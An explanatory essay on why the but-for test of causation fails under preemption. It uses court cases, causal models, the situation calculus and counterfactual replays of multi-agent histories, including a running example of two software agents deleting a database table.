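# Preemption and the But-For Test: Why Removing a Cause Need Not Remove Its Effect

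## The but-for test and the models in which it is run

Under the but-for test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action. Lawyers use the test to connect a defendant's conduct to a harm, and philosophers and computer scientists have built formal theories of causation on it. In most everyday cases it gives the answer people expect. It fails under preemption, where one event brings about an outcome and thereby stops a backup from doing so. Suppose a burglar smashes a shop window with a brick while an accomplice waits with a second brick, ready to throw it if the first one misses. The window would have broken even without the burglar's throw, so the throw fails the test although it caused the window to break.

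The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) credits David Hume with the first explicit version of the idea. In 1748 Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where objects like the first are always followed by objects like the second. He then added, as if restating this, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The definition describes a regularity, but the added clause is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had things gone differently. The two are not equivalent, because a cock's crow regularly comes before sunrise, yet the sun would rise without it. Hume did not pursue the counterfactual, and later empiricists found such claims too obscure to build on. In the 1970s, the philosopher David Lewis and others gave them a precise meaning. For Lewis, "without A, B would not have happened"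 is true when B does not happen in the possible world that lacks A but otherwise most resembles ours.

### The test in court

American courts often treat the test as the ordinary meaning of causal words in a statute. The U.S. Supreme Court did so in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), which concerned a federal law that sets a minimum sentence of 20 years when death "results from" a drug the defendant supplied. Joshua Banka had died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he bought from Marcus Burrage. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The Court held that a contribution was not enough. At least where the drug would not have killed on its own, the prosecution has to show that the victim would have lived without it.

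The opinion uses two examples to distinguish a necessary event from a merely helpful one. If a poisoner gives a dose to a man weakened by several diseases, the poison is a but-for cause of his death so long as he would have lived without it, even though the diseases contributed. If a baseball team wins 1–0 on a home run by its first batter, the home run is a but-for cause of the victory. If the team wins 5–2, the home run added to the score, but the team would have won without it.

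An outcome can have many but-for causes. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court case about employment discrimination, Justice Neil Gorsuch described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". His example was a collision that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn. If either driver had avoided their mistake, the cars would not have collided, so each mistake is a but-for cause. Passing the test does not settle liability. Criminal law generally requires legal or "proximate" cause as well as actual cause, which limits how remote a consequence a defendant must answer for.

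Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, relies on the same test. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it (reproduced in Open Casebook). Earlier editions let courts ask instead whether the conduct was a substantial contributing factor. Garmisa (2021) reports that the 2010 edition dropped this alternative and that its reasoning persuaded the highest court of Massachusetts, which now applies the but-for standard in most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

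### Actual causes and general tendencies

The test concerns actual causes, meaning particular events that caused a particular outcome. "Smoking causes cancer" instead describes a general tendency, and it can be true even if a particular smoker's cancer had another cause. Christopher Hitchcock explains in *Pearl on Actual Causation* (2021) that claims about actual causes depend on what actually happened, and that people usually make them afterwards. For example, it may be impossible to predict whether a girl will throw a stone at a window and hit it, but easy to judge once the window is broken that her throw broke it.

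Lawsuits over toxic substances often involve both sorts of claim. Studies of exposed groups can show that a chemical is capable of producing a disease. This evidence is relevant to the plaintiff's case but does not decide it, because, according to Open Casebook, she must still prove that she would not have suffered harm but for the defendant's conduct.

### Causal models

Applying the test requires working out what would have happened without the supposed cause, and intuition becomes a poor guide once several events interact. A causal model replaces intuition with a calculation. It represents a situation as a set of variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Joseph Halpern, 2018) gives the standard definition, which goes back to work by Judea Pearl. A model M is a pair (S, F), where S lists the variables and the values each can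 take, and F contains the equations.

Some variables are exogenous, meaning that factors outside the model determine their values. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. The other variables are endogenous, and each has an equation in F. Only endogenous variables can be causes or effects. If the equations contain no loops, the context and the equations together give every variable exactly one value.

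The equals sign in such an equation works like an assignment in a computer program. For example, either lightning or a dropped match can start a forest fire. If L stands for lightning, MD for the match and FF for the fire, and each is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). The values of L and MD determine FF. If a volcano sets the forest alight instead, we can't infer whether lightning struck or a match was dropped.

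The counterfactual part comes from intervention. To intervene on a variable X is to delete its equation, put X = x in its place and leave every other equation in force. The notation for this is X ← x. Hitchcock states the but-for test in these terms:

- X = x and Y = y are the actual values in the model.
- For some other value x′, the intervention X ← x′ changes the value of Y.

If both conditions hold, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y.

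In Hitchcock's simplest example, Suzy throws a rock at a window with nobody else around. ST stands for her throw, SF for the rock's flight, SH for its hitting the window and WB for the window's breaking. The equations are ST = 1, SF = ST, SH = SF and WB = SH, so all four variables have the value 1. The intervention ST ← 0 changes SF, SH and WB to 0 in turn, which means the window doesn't break. The throw is therefore a but-for cause of the breakage.

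If we intervene further along the chain and set SH ← 0, the window again survives. But Suzy still throws (ST = 1) and the rock still flies (SF = 1), because the equations for ST and SF do not contain SH. An intervention changes only what lies downstream of it, so the test never counts the impact as a cause of the throw.

Halpern argues that it is not circular to define causes with a model that already contains causal information, because the equations describe the effects of interventions and leave open which event caused the outcome on a given occasion. His argument is sound, but the result still depends on the modeler's choices. If a model of the forest fire has no variable for unattended campfires, a campfire can never count as the cause. Halpern thinks many disputes about causes are really disputes about which model fits the facts, and he considers it an advantage of the formalism that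 it makes these disputes explicit.

### Action histories

Causal models have no built-in notion of time or of an action's being possible. The situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about change that dates from the 1960s, has both. It represents what happened as a history, a recorded sequence of actions that starts from an initial state. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, use it to study causes in a simple model of a nuclear power plant. The main pieces of notation are these:

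- S0 is the initial situation, before any action.
- do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s.
- A fluent is a fact that can change. CSFailed(p, s), for instance, means that the cooling system of plant p has failed in situation s.
- Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s. The conditions for this are the action's preconditions.

Each fluent also has a successor-state axiom, which gives the exact conditions under which it holds after an action. For the cooling system, CSFailed holds after action a if a is the failure itself, or if the system had already failed and a is not a repair. A history is executable if every action in it was possible when it occurred. Because one action can occur several times, each occurrence has a time-stamp giving its position, counting from 0.

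Consider a short history in this plant. An operator measures the radiation, the cooling system fails, and the operator measures again:

do([mRad(P1), csFailure(P1), mRad(P1)], S0)

CSFailed is false in S0, becomes true after the failure, and stays true because nobody repairs anything. To run the but-for test on the failure, we replace it with a no-op, an action that is always possible and changes nothing. (Other replacements are available, and the choice can matter.) Both measurements remain possible and CSFailed stays false throughout, so the failure is a but-for cause. If we replace the first measurement instead, CSFailed is still true at the end, so that measurement is not a but-for cause.

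Removing an action can also change the outcome by leaving a later action's precondition unmet. In an example from Liu and Belle's *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025), a robot picks up a fragile object and drops it, and the object breaks. The robot can drop only what it is holding, so without the pickup the drop is impossible and the object stays whole. Anyone who edits a history therefore has to check which later actions could still have taken place before looking at the outcome.

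Liu and Belle see a further advantage in the situation calculus. Someone must pick up an object before dropping it, but picking it up does not cause the drop. A precondition expresses this dependence directly, whereas they argue that an equation in a causal model would represent it as causation. The situation calculus takes more work, however, because the modeler has to write down the preconditions and effects of every action.

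### Two agents and one table

Both kinds of model give a clear result when only one event could have produced the outcome. Suppose instead that two software agents, A and B, can administer the same database. At 10:00 A issues a command that deletes the customer table. At 10:01 B issues the same command, but the table is already gone. Which agent caused the loss?

Let DA and DB stand for the two commands, SA and SB for successful deletions by A and by B, and Gone for the loss of the table. The context makes both agents issue their commands, so DA = 1 and DB = 1. The remaining equations are:

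- SA = DA
- SB = DB and not SA
- Gone = SA or SB

The equation for SB encodes the order of events, since B's command succeeds only if A's has not already succeeded. Solving the equations gives the first row of the following table, and the other rows show the results of interventions.

| | DA | DB | SA | SB | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DA ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
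| DB ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DA ← 0 and DB ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting DA to 0 makes SA 0. That makes "DB and not SA" true, so SB becomes 1 and Gone stays at 1. The table would still have disappeared, but a minute later. A's command is therefore not a but-for cause of the loss, even though it deleted the table. B's command also fails the test, which is the right result.

In this case of preemption, A's command caused the loss and thereby stopped B's from causing it. B's command was the backup, an event that would have produced the outcome if the actual cause had been absent. Hitchcock traces the difficulty to a 1925 law review article. Most philosophers conclude that an event can be a cause without being a but-for cause, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Northcott dissents, denying that preemption undermines the link between the two.

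The database example has the same structure as the standard case in the literature, in which Suzy (agent A) and Billy (agent B) both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the glass, and Billy's passes through the empty frame. ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the window, and WB for the window breaking. The equations are SH = ST, BH = BT and not SH, and WB = SH or BH. Both have perfect aim, so if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the window.

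A shorter model, Gone = DA or DB, would also give the correct values and counterfactuals. But it treats the two agents identically, so no definition of cause could use it to pick out A alone. The variables SA and SB distinguish them. Liu and Belle are suspicious of such additions, because a modeler who specifies whose action achieved the goal has nearly specified the answer. This objection is weaker for the database, because an investigator needs no theory of causation to check in the server's log whether a command succeeded, just as a witness needs none to see whose rock hit the window.

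The same failure appears in an action history. The actions deleteA and deleteB are always possible, just as a "delete the table if it exists" command runs without an error when there is no table. Gone holds after an action if the action is either deletion or if Gone already held. In the recorded history, deleteA occurs at time-stamp 0 and deleteB at time-stamp 1, so deleteA makes Gone true. If a no-op replaces deleteA, deleteB makes Gone true instead. Khan and colleagues prove that, in general, replacing a cause with a no-op is not guaranteed to remove the effect or to make the rest of the history impossible.

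### A backup that never acts

In a variant of the example, B is a watchdog that makes sure the customer table is deleted. It issues a command only if A has not, so the equation for DB becomes DB = not DA. The other equations stay the same. A issues its command, so DB = 0, SA = 1, SB = 0 and Gone = 1. If DA is set to 0 instead, DB becomes 1 and SA becomes 0, so B's deletion succeeds and Gone is still 1.

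Hitchcock has a matching story in which Billy decides to let Suzy throw first but would have thrown if she hadn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assassins aiming at a dictator, one of whom holds his fire when he sees his partner pull her trigger. These are cases of early preemption, in which the backup stops before the outcome occurs. The original database example is a case of late preemption, in which the backup runs to completion but the outcome has already occurred. Hitchcock remarks that the names are not very intuitive.

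In the late variant, the log contains B's command and its failure. In the early variant, it may contain nothing from B, and the backup exists only as a rule about what B would have done. The equation DB = not DA expresses that rule. An investigator who has only a list of the actions that took place can miss the watchdog, because the list omits the rule.

### When neither event comes first

Overdetermination resembles preemption but lacks its asymmetry. Two or more events each suffice for the outcome, and none comes first. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the window at the same instant, neither throw is a but-for cause of the breakage, since the other would have been enough. The same is true of the forest fire if lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match and either one suffices. Setting either L or MD alone to 0 leaves FF at 1. If the wood had been so wet that the fire needed both, the equation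 would have been FF = min(L, MD), and both events would have been but-for causes.

Opinions differ on the right answer here. Hitchcock says most people judge that both throws caused the window to break, though he allows that they may instead be parts of one joint cause. Lewis thought that such cases produce no clear judgment and so make poor tests of a theory. In *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged a special rule for several causes that each suffice, but did not need to apply it because no evidence showed that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. In the case of Suzy's earlier rock, by contrast, almost everyone agrees that she broke the window and Billy did not, yet the but-for test gives the same result for both of them.

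## Replacing an action with a no-op and replaying the history

To run the but-for test on a recorded history, an investigator changes one action and works out how the rest would have gone. There are five steps:

1. Fix the history and the outcome. The outcome has to be false at the start and true at the end.
2. Choose one occurrence of an action by its time-stamp.
3. Put a no-op at that time-stamp and leave every other action in place.
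4. Check that each of the other actions is still possible when its turn comes.
5. Look at the end of the new history. If the outcome no longer holds there, the action was a but-for cause of it.

Even the first step requires a decision, because an outcome can be an event or a lasting condition. Hopkins and Pearl's *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus* describes a man who blows out a candle with five minutes of wax left. He caused the candle to go out, but he did not cause the room to be dark an hour later, since the candle would have burned down by then. Similarly, agent A's command passes the test if the outcome is that the customer table disappeared at 10:00, because without the command it would have disappeared at 10:01, but fails if the outcome is that the table was missing at noon. Khan and colleagues, like Liu and Belle, ask about conditions that hold at the end of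 the history.

### The single-action counterfactual

Khan and colleagues give a formal definition of the edited history. A history s′ is a single-action counterfactual of s if it meets these conditions:

- The two histories are identical up to some time-stamp ts.
- At ts, s contains an action a and s′ contains a different action a′.
- At every later time-stamp, they again contain the same action.

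A stricter version also requires s′ to be executable. For the but-for test, a′ is the no-op.

With this definition, Khan and colleagues can state precisely, in their Theorem 7.3, that the outcome may survive the replacement of its cause. The proof uses a counterexample from the nuclear plant. The pipe ruptures, an operator measures the radiation and repairs the pipe, and then the pipe ruptures twice more:

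do([rup(P1), mRad(P1), fixP(P1), rup(P1), rup(P1)], S0)

The outcome is that the pipe is ruptured at the end. Its primary cause is the action that directly brings about the outcome that then persists, which here is the rupture at time-stamp 3. In this model a rupture is always possible, even in a pipe that has already ruptured. If a no-op replaces the rupture at 3, all the other actions can still occur, and the rupture at 4 breaks the pipe instead. This is late preemption without rival agents, since the backup is a second occurrence of the same action.

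Khan and colleagues respond by also replacing the backups, one after another, until they reach what they call a defused history. But even a single replacement involves three choices that can change the verdict: what to put in the action's place, what to do with later actions it makes impossible, and whether other agents may react.

### What takes the action's place

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of methods for analyzing AI agents, mentions three ways to change an event before rerunning the rest: deleting, replacing or neutralizing it. A no-op neutralizes the action.

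Deleting an action is often equivalent to replacing it with a no-op when only the order of actions matters, but it can give the wrong result when timing matters. In the timed version of the nuclear plant example, the core starts at −50 degrees and heats by 35 degrees per second if the pipe has ruptured, by 55 if the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have happened. Suppose the pipe ruptures at second 5, the cooling system fails at second 15, and the operator measures the radiation at second 20 and repairs the pipe at second 26. The temperature is 300 degrees at second 15, 800 at second 20 and 1,400 at second 26.

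Suppose the outcome is a core temperature of at least 1,000 degrees at the time of the last action. Deleting the repair makes the measurement the last action, so the history ends at second 20, when the core is only 800 degrees. The repair would then count as a but-for cause of the overheating, which is absurd. Replacing the repair with a no-op avoids this mistake because a no-op keeps the clock time of the action it replaces. With a no-op at second 26, the temperature is still 1,400 degrees, so the repair is not a but-for cause.

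A no-op changes nothing by itself, but the core keeps heating while the operator does nothing. Four seconds after the repair, the temperature is 1,620 degrees, but it would be 1,800 if a no-op replaced the repair. Doing nothing therefore has consequences whenever the real action interrupted a process or stopped somebody else from stepping in. In such cases the test compares the action with a failure to act, and the result depends on what that failure would have allowed.

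Omissions are also difficult to test this way. In an example from Hopkins and Pearl, two assassins shoot a man at the same time, and either shot would have killed him. A bystander could have jumped in front of one bullet but did not. In a causal model, the bystander's inaction and the shot he could have blocked play identical roles in the equation for the death, although people judge them differently. An action history distinguishes them because it records the shot but not the inaction. But an omission then has no entry to replace with a no-op, so the investigator has to test it by inserting a specific action that the person could have taken.

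Comparing an action with a specific alternative also makes sense where doing nothing was not a realistic option. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulate a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment fails after the clinician follows the AI's recommendation at step 10 to use mechanical ventilation. The researchers estimate an 82% likelihood that the treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors. Comparing ventilation with no treatment, rather than with vasopressors, might give a different result.

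An action is a but-for cause if at least one alternative to it would have changed the outcome, so it passes the test more easily when the investigator can try many alternatives. A finding should therefore name the alternative used. Some methods choose the alternative at random. *MACIE* (2025) replaces all of one agent's actions with a sequence from a baseline policy and averages the outcome over several draws. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a single step from the same language model.

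### When later actions become impossible

If a replacement leaves a later action without its precondition, the whole new history counts as impossible under the executable version of the single-action counterfactual. Liu and Belle instead filter the history by going through the remaining actions in order, keeping each one that is possible after the actions already kept and dropping the others.

The two conventions can disagree. Consider another history from the nuclear plant, in which the cooling system fails, the operator repairs it, and it fails again:

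do([mRad(P1), csFailure(P1), fixCS(P1), mRad(P1), csFailure(P1), mRad(P1)], S0)

The cooling system can fail only while it is working, and the operator can repair it only after it has failed. The outcome is that the system has failed at the end.

| Action replaced with a no-op | Later action that becomes impossible | State at the end after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| First failure (time-stamp 1) | The repair | Failed |
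| Repair (time-stamp 2) | The second failure | Failed |
| Second failure (time-stamp 4) | None | Working |
| Any measurement | None | Failed |

Khan and colleagues report that an earlier definition by Khan and Lespérance counts both failures and the repair as causes. The second failure is the primary cause. The repair made that failure possible, and the first failure made the repair possible. The but-for test also identifies all three as causes if an impossible history counts as a pass, but only the second failure if impossible histories are filtered out.

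Filtering gives the better answer if the question is why the system was broken at the end, because without the repair it would have stayed broken. If the question is why the second failure occurred, the repair is one of the causes, since a system that is already broken cannot fail again.

Treating every impossible history as a pass also produces false positives. In the earlier example with three ruptures, replacing the first rupture with a no-op makes the repair impossible, so the first rupture passes the test even though the operator repaired its damage before the pipe broke again. With filtering, the replay skips the repair, the later ruptures still occur, and the first rupture fails the test.

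But filtering also assumes that an agent whose action has become impossible does nothing instead, and it relies on the preconditions the modeler has written. Hopkins and Pearl use a similar procedure for a firing squad in which a captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. In their model, a rifleman can shoot only if he has seen a signal, so removing the signal makes both shots, and therefore the death, impossible. This precondition represents the rifleman's obedience, since he is physically able to shoot without a signal.

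Hopkins and Pearl make an exception for actions that the investigator deliberately sets. To find out what would have happened if the captain had not signaled but the second rifleman had shot anyway, they remove the signal and make the second shot occur whether or not its precondition holds. The first rifleman doesn't shoot, but the second does, and the prisoner dies.

Filtering a history by preconditions only removes actions, so it can represent an agent that would have reacted by not acting, but not one that would have stepped in.

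### Whether the other agents may react

Agent B, the watchdog that deletes the customer table only if A has not, is such an agent. In the recorded history A deletes the table at time-stamp 0 and B does nothing at time-stamp 1:

do([deleteA, noOp], S0)

If the investigator replaces deleteA with a no-op and keeps the rest of the record, the new history consists of two no-ops and the table survives, so A's command passes the but-for test. If B is free to react, it issues its own command at time-stamp 1 and the table is deleted anyway, so A's command fails the test. Letting B react makes no difference in the original example, where B issues its command whatever A does, because deleteB is already in the record and the table disappears in both replays.

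Keeping the other agents' recorded actions fixed requires only a log and a description of what each action does. Letting the agents react also requires their decision rules. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) write these rules as equations in a causal model, where each agent's action depends on its information and a random factor. To replay a history, they replace one action, reuse the random factors from the real history, and let the other agents respond to the changed situation.

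The result can depend on the model, because two models may predict the same frequency for each outcome but differ in what they predict would have happened on this occasion. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic therefore restrict their experiments to a class of models that rules out one type of unintuitive counterfactual.

The environment can also react. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) describes a robot that may or may not become vulnerable when it moves to a risky location, so the same sequence of actions can lead to different situations. If the investigator substitutes a move that the robot never made, the log contains no reaction to it. The paper's framework distinguishes what certainly caused an outcome from what possibly caused it. An earlier method checked every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially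 with the number of uncertain actions.

Letting agents react gives better predictions of what would have happened, but neither letting them react nor holding their actions fixed is always right for finding causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, an assassin sees this and responds by adding poison, and the victim survives. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic discuss this case and argue that the antidote should not count as a cause of the survival, because the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee without it. The following table compares this case with the watchdog and the firing squad.

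| Action replaced | Outcome | Record kept | Others free to react | Usual judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's deletion, with B as watchdog | Table is gone | Outcome disappears | Outcome remains | A cause |
| Captain's signal | Prisoner is dead | Outcome remains | Outcome disappears | A cause |
| Bodyguard's antidote | Victim is alive | Outcome disappears | Outcome remains | Not a cause |

Keeping the later actions as recorded gives the usual judgment only in the watchdog case, while letting the agents react gives it only in the other two. The captain affects the prisoner through the riflemen, so keeping their shots after removing the signal hides the captain's contribution. In the watchdog case, B's reaction opens a route to the loss that played no part in what happened. In the antidote case, keeping the record preserves a poisoning that happened only because of the antidote, which makes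 the antidote appear to have saved someone.

An investigator can also calculate both effects and compare them. In the 2024 sepsis study, Triantafyllou and colleagues define the total counterfactual effect of an alternative action as the expected outcome under that action, given the real history, minus the real outcome. This calculation lets all later agents respond to the change. The state-specific effect is calculated the same way, but with the agents' later actions fixed at their recorded values. In the watchdog example, let the outcome be 1 if the table is gone and 0 if it is not. Replacing A's deletion with a no-op has a total effect of 1 − 1 = 0 and a state-specific effect of 0 − 1 = −1. The effects differ only because B deletes the table when it is free to respond to A's no-op.

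In the sepsis example, the researchers attribute 45.6% of the total effect (about 0.37 of 0.82) to how the clinician and the AI would have acted after the override, and the other 54.4% to the override's influence on the patient's condition. A replay that kept all the later treatments would leave out the first share, but it would not necessarily yield the remaining 0.45, because the effect with the agents' actions fixed and the effect through their actions alone do not always add up to the total. To get an exact sum, the researchers measure the patient's share in reverse. They start from the world with the override and calculate what changes if the override affects the agents' later actions but not the patient's condition.

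### Removing an initial stretch of the history

Liu and Belle apply the but-for test to a whole initial stretch of the history at once. They keep the record and filter out impossible actions. Let z be the history and z′ an initial stretch of it. Then z′ is the achievement cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. If we remove z′ and filter what is left, the outcome is false at the end.
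2. The outcome is true at the end of z′ and stays true through the rest of z.
3. No shorter initial stretch meets conditions 1 and 2.

The third condition ensures there is only one such cause. Suppose a robot picks up a fragile object C, drops it, and then picks up another object D. The outcome is that C is broken. Picking up C meets condition 1, since the robot cannot drop C without it, but not condition 2, because C is still whole at that point. The stretch pickup(C), drop(C) meets both, so it is the cause, and the test correctly leaves out pickup(D).

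The verdict is more surprising when two actions compete. Suppose the history is pickup(C), pickup(D), and the outcome is that the robot is holding C or D. The outcome is true as soon as the robot picks up C. But if we remove pickup(C), the robot still picks up D, so condition 1 fails. Only the complete history meets all the conditions, so the cause includes both actions, and the test disregards which came first. Liu and Belle concede that this may seem counterintuitive, because pickup(C) is what achieved the goal. In *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?* (2025), a shorter version of the work, they call pickup(C) part of a cause and attribute the result to the trouble counterfactual tests have with preemption.

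The same analysis applies to the two deletion commands. Under this test, the cause of the loss is deleteA together with deleteB, even though B's command found no table to delete. If B is a watchdog that did nothing, the cause is deleteA alone. An investigator using this test would implicate a backup that tried to delete the table and failed, but not one that was ready to delete it and never had to.

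Liu and Belle's Example 9 has an even odder result. The robot picks up C and drops it, then picks up D, quenches it (cools it rapidly, which makes it fragile) and drops it. The outcome is that C or D is broken. The test identifies the cause as pickup(C), drop(C), pickup(D), although one would expect only the first two actions. Removing those two isn't enough, because the robot still breaks D. The test has to remove pickup(D) as well, so that the robot isn't holding D and can't quench or drop it.

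Picking up D did nothing to break C, but it is part of the cause because removing it disables the backup. Liu and Belle defend the result as correct counterfactual analysis but list such cases as a limitation. When several sequences of actions compete, the cause generally contains every sequence except the last, plus part of the last.

The test also includes irrelevant actions at the beginning, because the cause has to be an unbroken stretch from the start. If the robot picks up D, picks up C and drops C, the cause of C being broken includes pickup(D). Although the stretch can include too much, Liu and Belle prove that it always contains every action that an earlier definition by Batusov and Soutchanski identifies, namely the action that directly achieved the outcome and those that enabled it. It is safer to look for the cause within the stretch than to assume that every action in it is a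 cause.

The test is attractive because it is simple and requires little computation. Liu and Belle measure its running time by assuming a projection oracle, an imaginary device that determines in one step whether a condition holds after a given sequence of actions. Without restrictions on the domain, no algorithm can answer all such questions. A history of n actions has n initial stretches to try, and each takes up to about n steps to check, so the total is of order n². Liu and Belle reduce this to order n log n by first testing a stretch of half the length and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. For a log of 1,000 actions, that means roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million.

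Halving works only if every stretch longer than a successful one also succeeds, and condition 1 does not guarantee this. Suppose that A deletes the table, an administrator issues a command that locks the table if it exists, and B issues a deletion that works only if the table is unlocked. If we remove A's command, the lock blocks B's deletion, so A's command alone is the cause. If we remove the lock command too, B's deletion succeeds and condition 1 fails. A search that tries the two-action stretch first will therefore move on to longer stretches and miss the right answer. Checking the stretches one by one, from the shortest up, avoids this error but still takes on the order of n² checks.

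## Finding out why the outcome survived

If an outcome survives the removal of an action, the but-for test has shown only that the outcome did not need the action. There are five common reasons for this, and some of them are compatible with the action's having caused the outcome. The customer table can illustrate all five:

- Early preemption: A deletes the table, and B, the watchdog, stands down.
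- Late preemption: A deletes the table at 10:00, and B's command at 10:01 finds nothing to delete.
- Overdetermination: at 10:00 a cleanup job deletes every table that anyone has flagged, and both A and B have flagged the customer table.
- A switch: a scheduler redirects a deletion job to A, which deletes the table. Without the redirection, the job would have gone to B. A switch only selects which of two routes leads to an outcome that occurs either way.
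- Irrelevance: an analyst reads the table at 9:55, and A deletes it at 10:00.

### Reading the replay and the log

In a replay, the investigator can check both whether the outcome occurred and what happened to the rival, meaning whatever else produced the outcome or would have produced it. In the following table, 1 means that the rival's action or effect occurred, and 0 means that it did not.

| Action replaced with a no-op | Did its own effect arrive? | Rival's action | Rival's effect | Diagnosis |
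|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's command, with B as watchdog | Yes | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Early preemption |
| A's command, with B a minute behind | Yes | Stays 1 | 0 to 1 | Late preemption |
| A's flag, with B's flag also set | Yes | Stays 1 | Stays 1 | Overdetermination |
| Scheduler's redirection to A | Yes | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Switch |
| Analyst's reading | No | Stays 1 | Stays 1 | Irrelevant |
| B's command, a minute behind A | No | Stays 1 | Stays 1 | A backup that came too late |

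The column for the rival's action shows whether the absence of the tested action triggers the rival. That absence triggers the watchdog but not the late backup, whose command is in the history either way.

The equation for the outcome is not enough to tell these cases apart. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, compare two models with the same outcome equation, Y = X or W. In one, W does not depend on X and both happen to be 1, so Y is overdetermined. In the other, X is a switch and W is a relay that is on exactly when X is off (W = not X). The models differ only in the equation for W, so an investigator has to find out what controls the rival cause, W, as well as what controls the outcome.

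A log supplies some of this information, such as the failure of B's late command. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that "preemption requires proof" of this kind. Roughly, if an event would have passed the but-for test had some of the known causes been different, we should treat it as a cause too, unless something other than those causes shows that it never took effect. B's command would have passed the test if A had not acted, but its recorded failure (SB = 0) proves that it contributed nothing.

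Dyrkolbotn contrasts this with a poisoning in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. Bob would have died even without Jane's half, so under some definitions it is not a cause. But nothing in the story shows that Julie's poison stopped Jane's from working, so Dyrkolbotn counts both women as contributing to the death.

This is a sensible default for events in the log. To find a watchdog that left no entry, the investigator would have to read its code or look for other days when A did nothing and B stepped in.

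Timestamps can also mislead. Suppose A flagged the table at 9:00 and B flagged it at 9:30. A acted first, but both flags were in place when the cleanup job ran, so this is still overdetermination. The test is whether one effect arrived in time to prevent the other. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, makes the same point with poisoned coffee. If two assassins poison one cup, it doesn't matter who went first, because the victim drinks both doses. If two bodyguards add an antidote to a poisoned cup, the first antidote neutralizes the poison and leaves none for the second to neutralize, so the case is more like late preemption.

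### When a failed test means irrelevance

An action can be irrelevant even if the model contains a route from it to the outcome. In an example that Lee and Bareinboim take from Halpern, one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third kills the prisoner with his own gun. The equation for the death is D = (A and B) or C, where A is the loading, B the second man's shot and C the third man's. Loading the gun could have led to the death, but it did not contribute on this occasion because the second man did not shoot (B = 0).

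Hitchcock proposes a way to tell when a failed but-for test rules out causation. He divides each variable's values into default values, roughly what happens if nothing intervenes, and deviant values. The variables on the routes from an action to an outcome form a self-contained network if each takes a default value when the variables that feed into it within the network do. Hitchcock argues that people's judgments follow the but-for test closely in a self-contained network. In other networks, a failed test leaves open whether the action caused the outcome.

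In the bodyguard case, an assassin adds poison because the bodyguard has given the victim an antidote. If a no-op replaces the antidote, the assassin adds no poison and the victim stays alive. Everything then takes its default value, so the negative result of the but-for test holds and the antidote did not cause the survival. Hitchcock reports that many people agree with this verdict, though by no means all. In the watchdog case, if a no-op replaces A's deletion, B issues a command to delete the table. Here a deviant event follows from a default one, so failing the but-for test does not rule out A's deletion as a cause.

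The check is easy to apply to a replay. If removing the action triggers something unusual that produces the outcome, the investigator should not treat the action as irrelevant. But the check doesn't distinguish a watchdog from a switch, because the scheduler's no-op also triggers a deletion by B, and the two cases have identical entries in the earlier table.

### Why a watchdog resembles a switch

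The resemblance goes deeper than the choice of columns. Let R stand for the scheduler's redirection, and let TA and TB stand for the deletions by A and B. The equations are TA = R, TB = not R, and Gone = TA or TB. If we leave out the intermediate steps, they reduce to:

Gone = R or not R

In the watchdog model, SA = DA and DB = not DA. B's deletion succeeds if DB is 1 and SA is 0, which is the case exactly when DA is 0. The model therefore reduces to:

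Gone = DA or not DA

Both equations have the form Y = X or not X, so Y is 1 whatever X is. A definition of cause that uses only the equations and the actual values cannot distinguish the two cases. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that, in a model this coarse, any definition that excludes the switch as a cause must also exclude the preempting cause. They call distinguishing preemption from switching "a modeling question, not a definitional one".

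Late preemption is just as easy to misrepresent. Lee and Bareinboim write its coarse equation as Y = X or (B and not X), where X is the action that came first and B is the backup. If the modeler fixes B = 1 as a background condition, the equation again becomes Y = X or not X, which describes a switch. If B remains a variable, the equation gives the same results as Y = X or B, which describes overdetermination. A modeler who leaves out the intermediate steps can thus make late preemption look like either one without stating anything false about the outcome.

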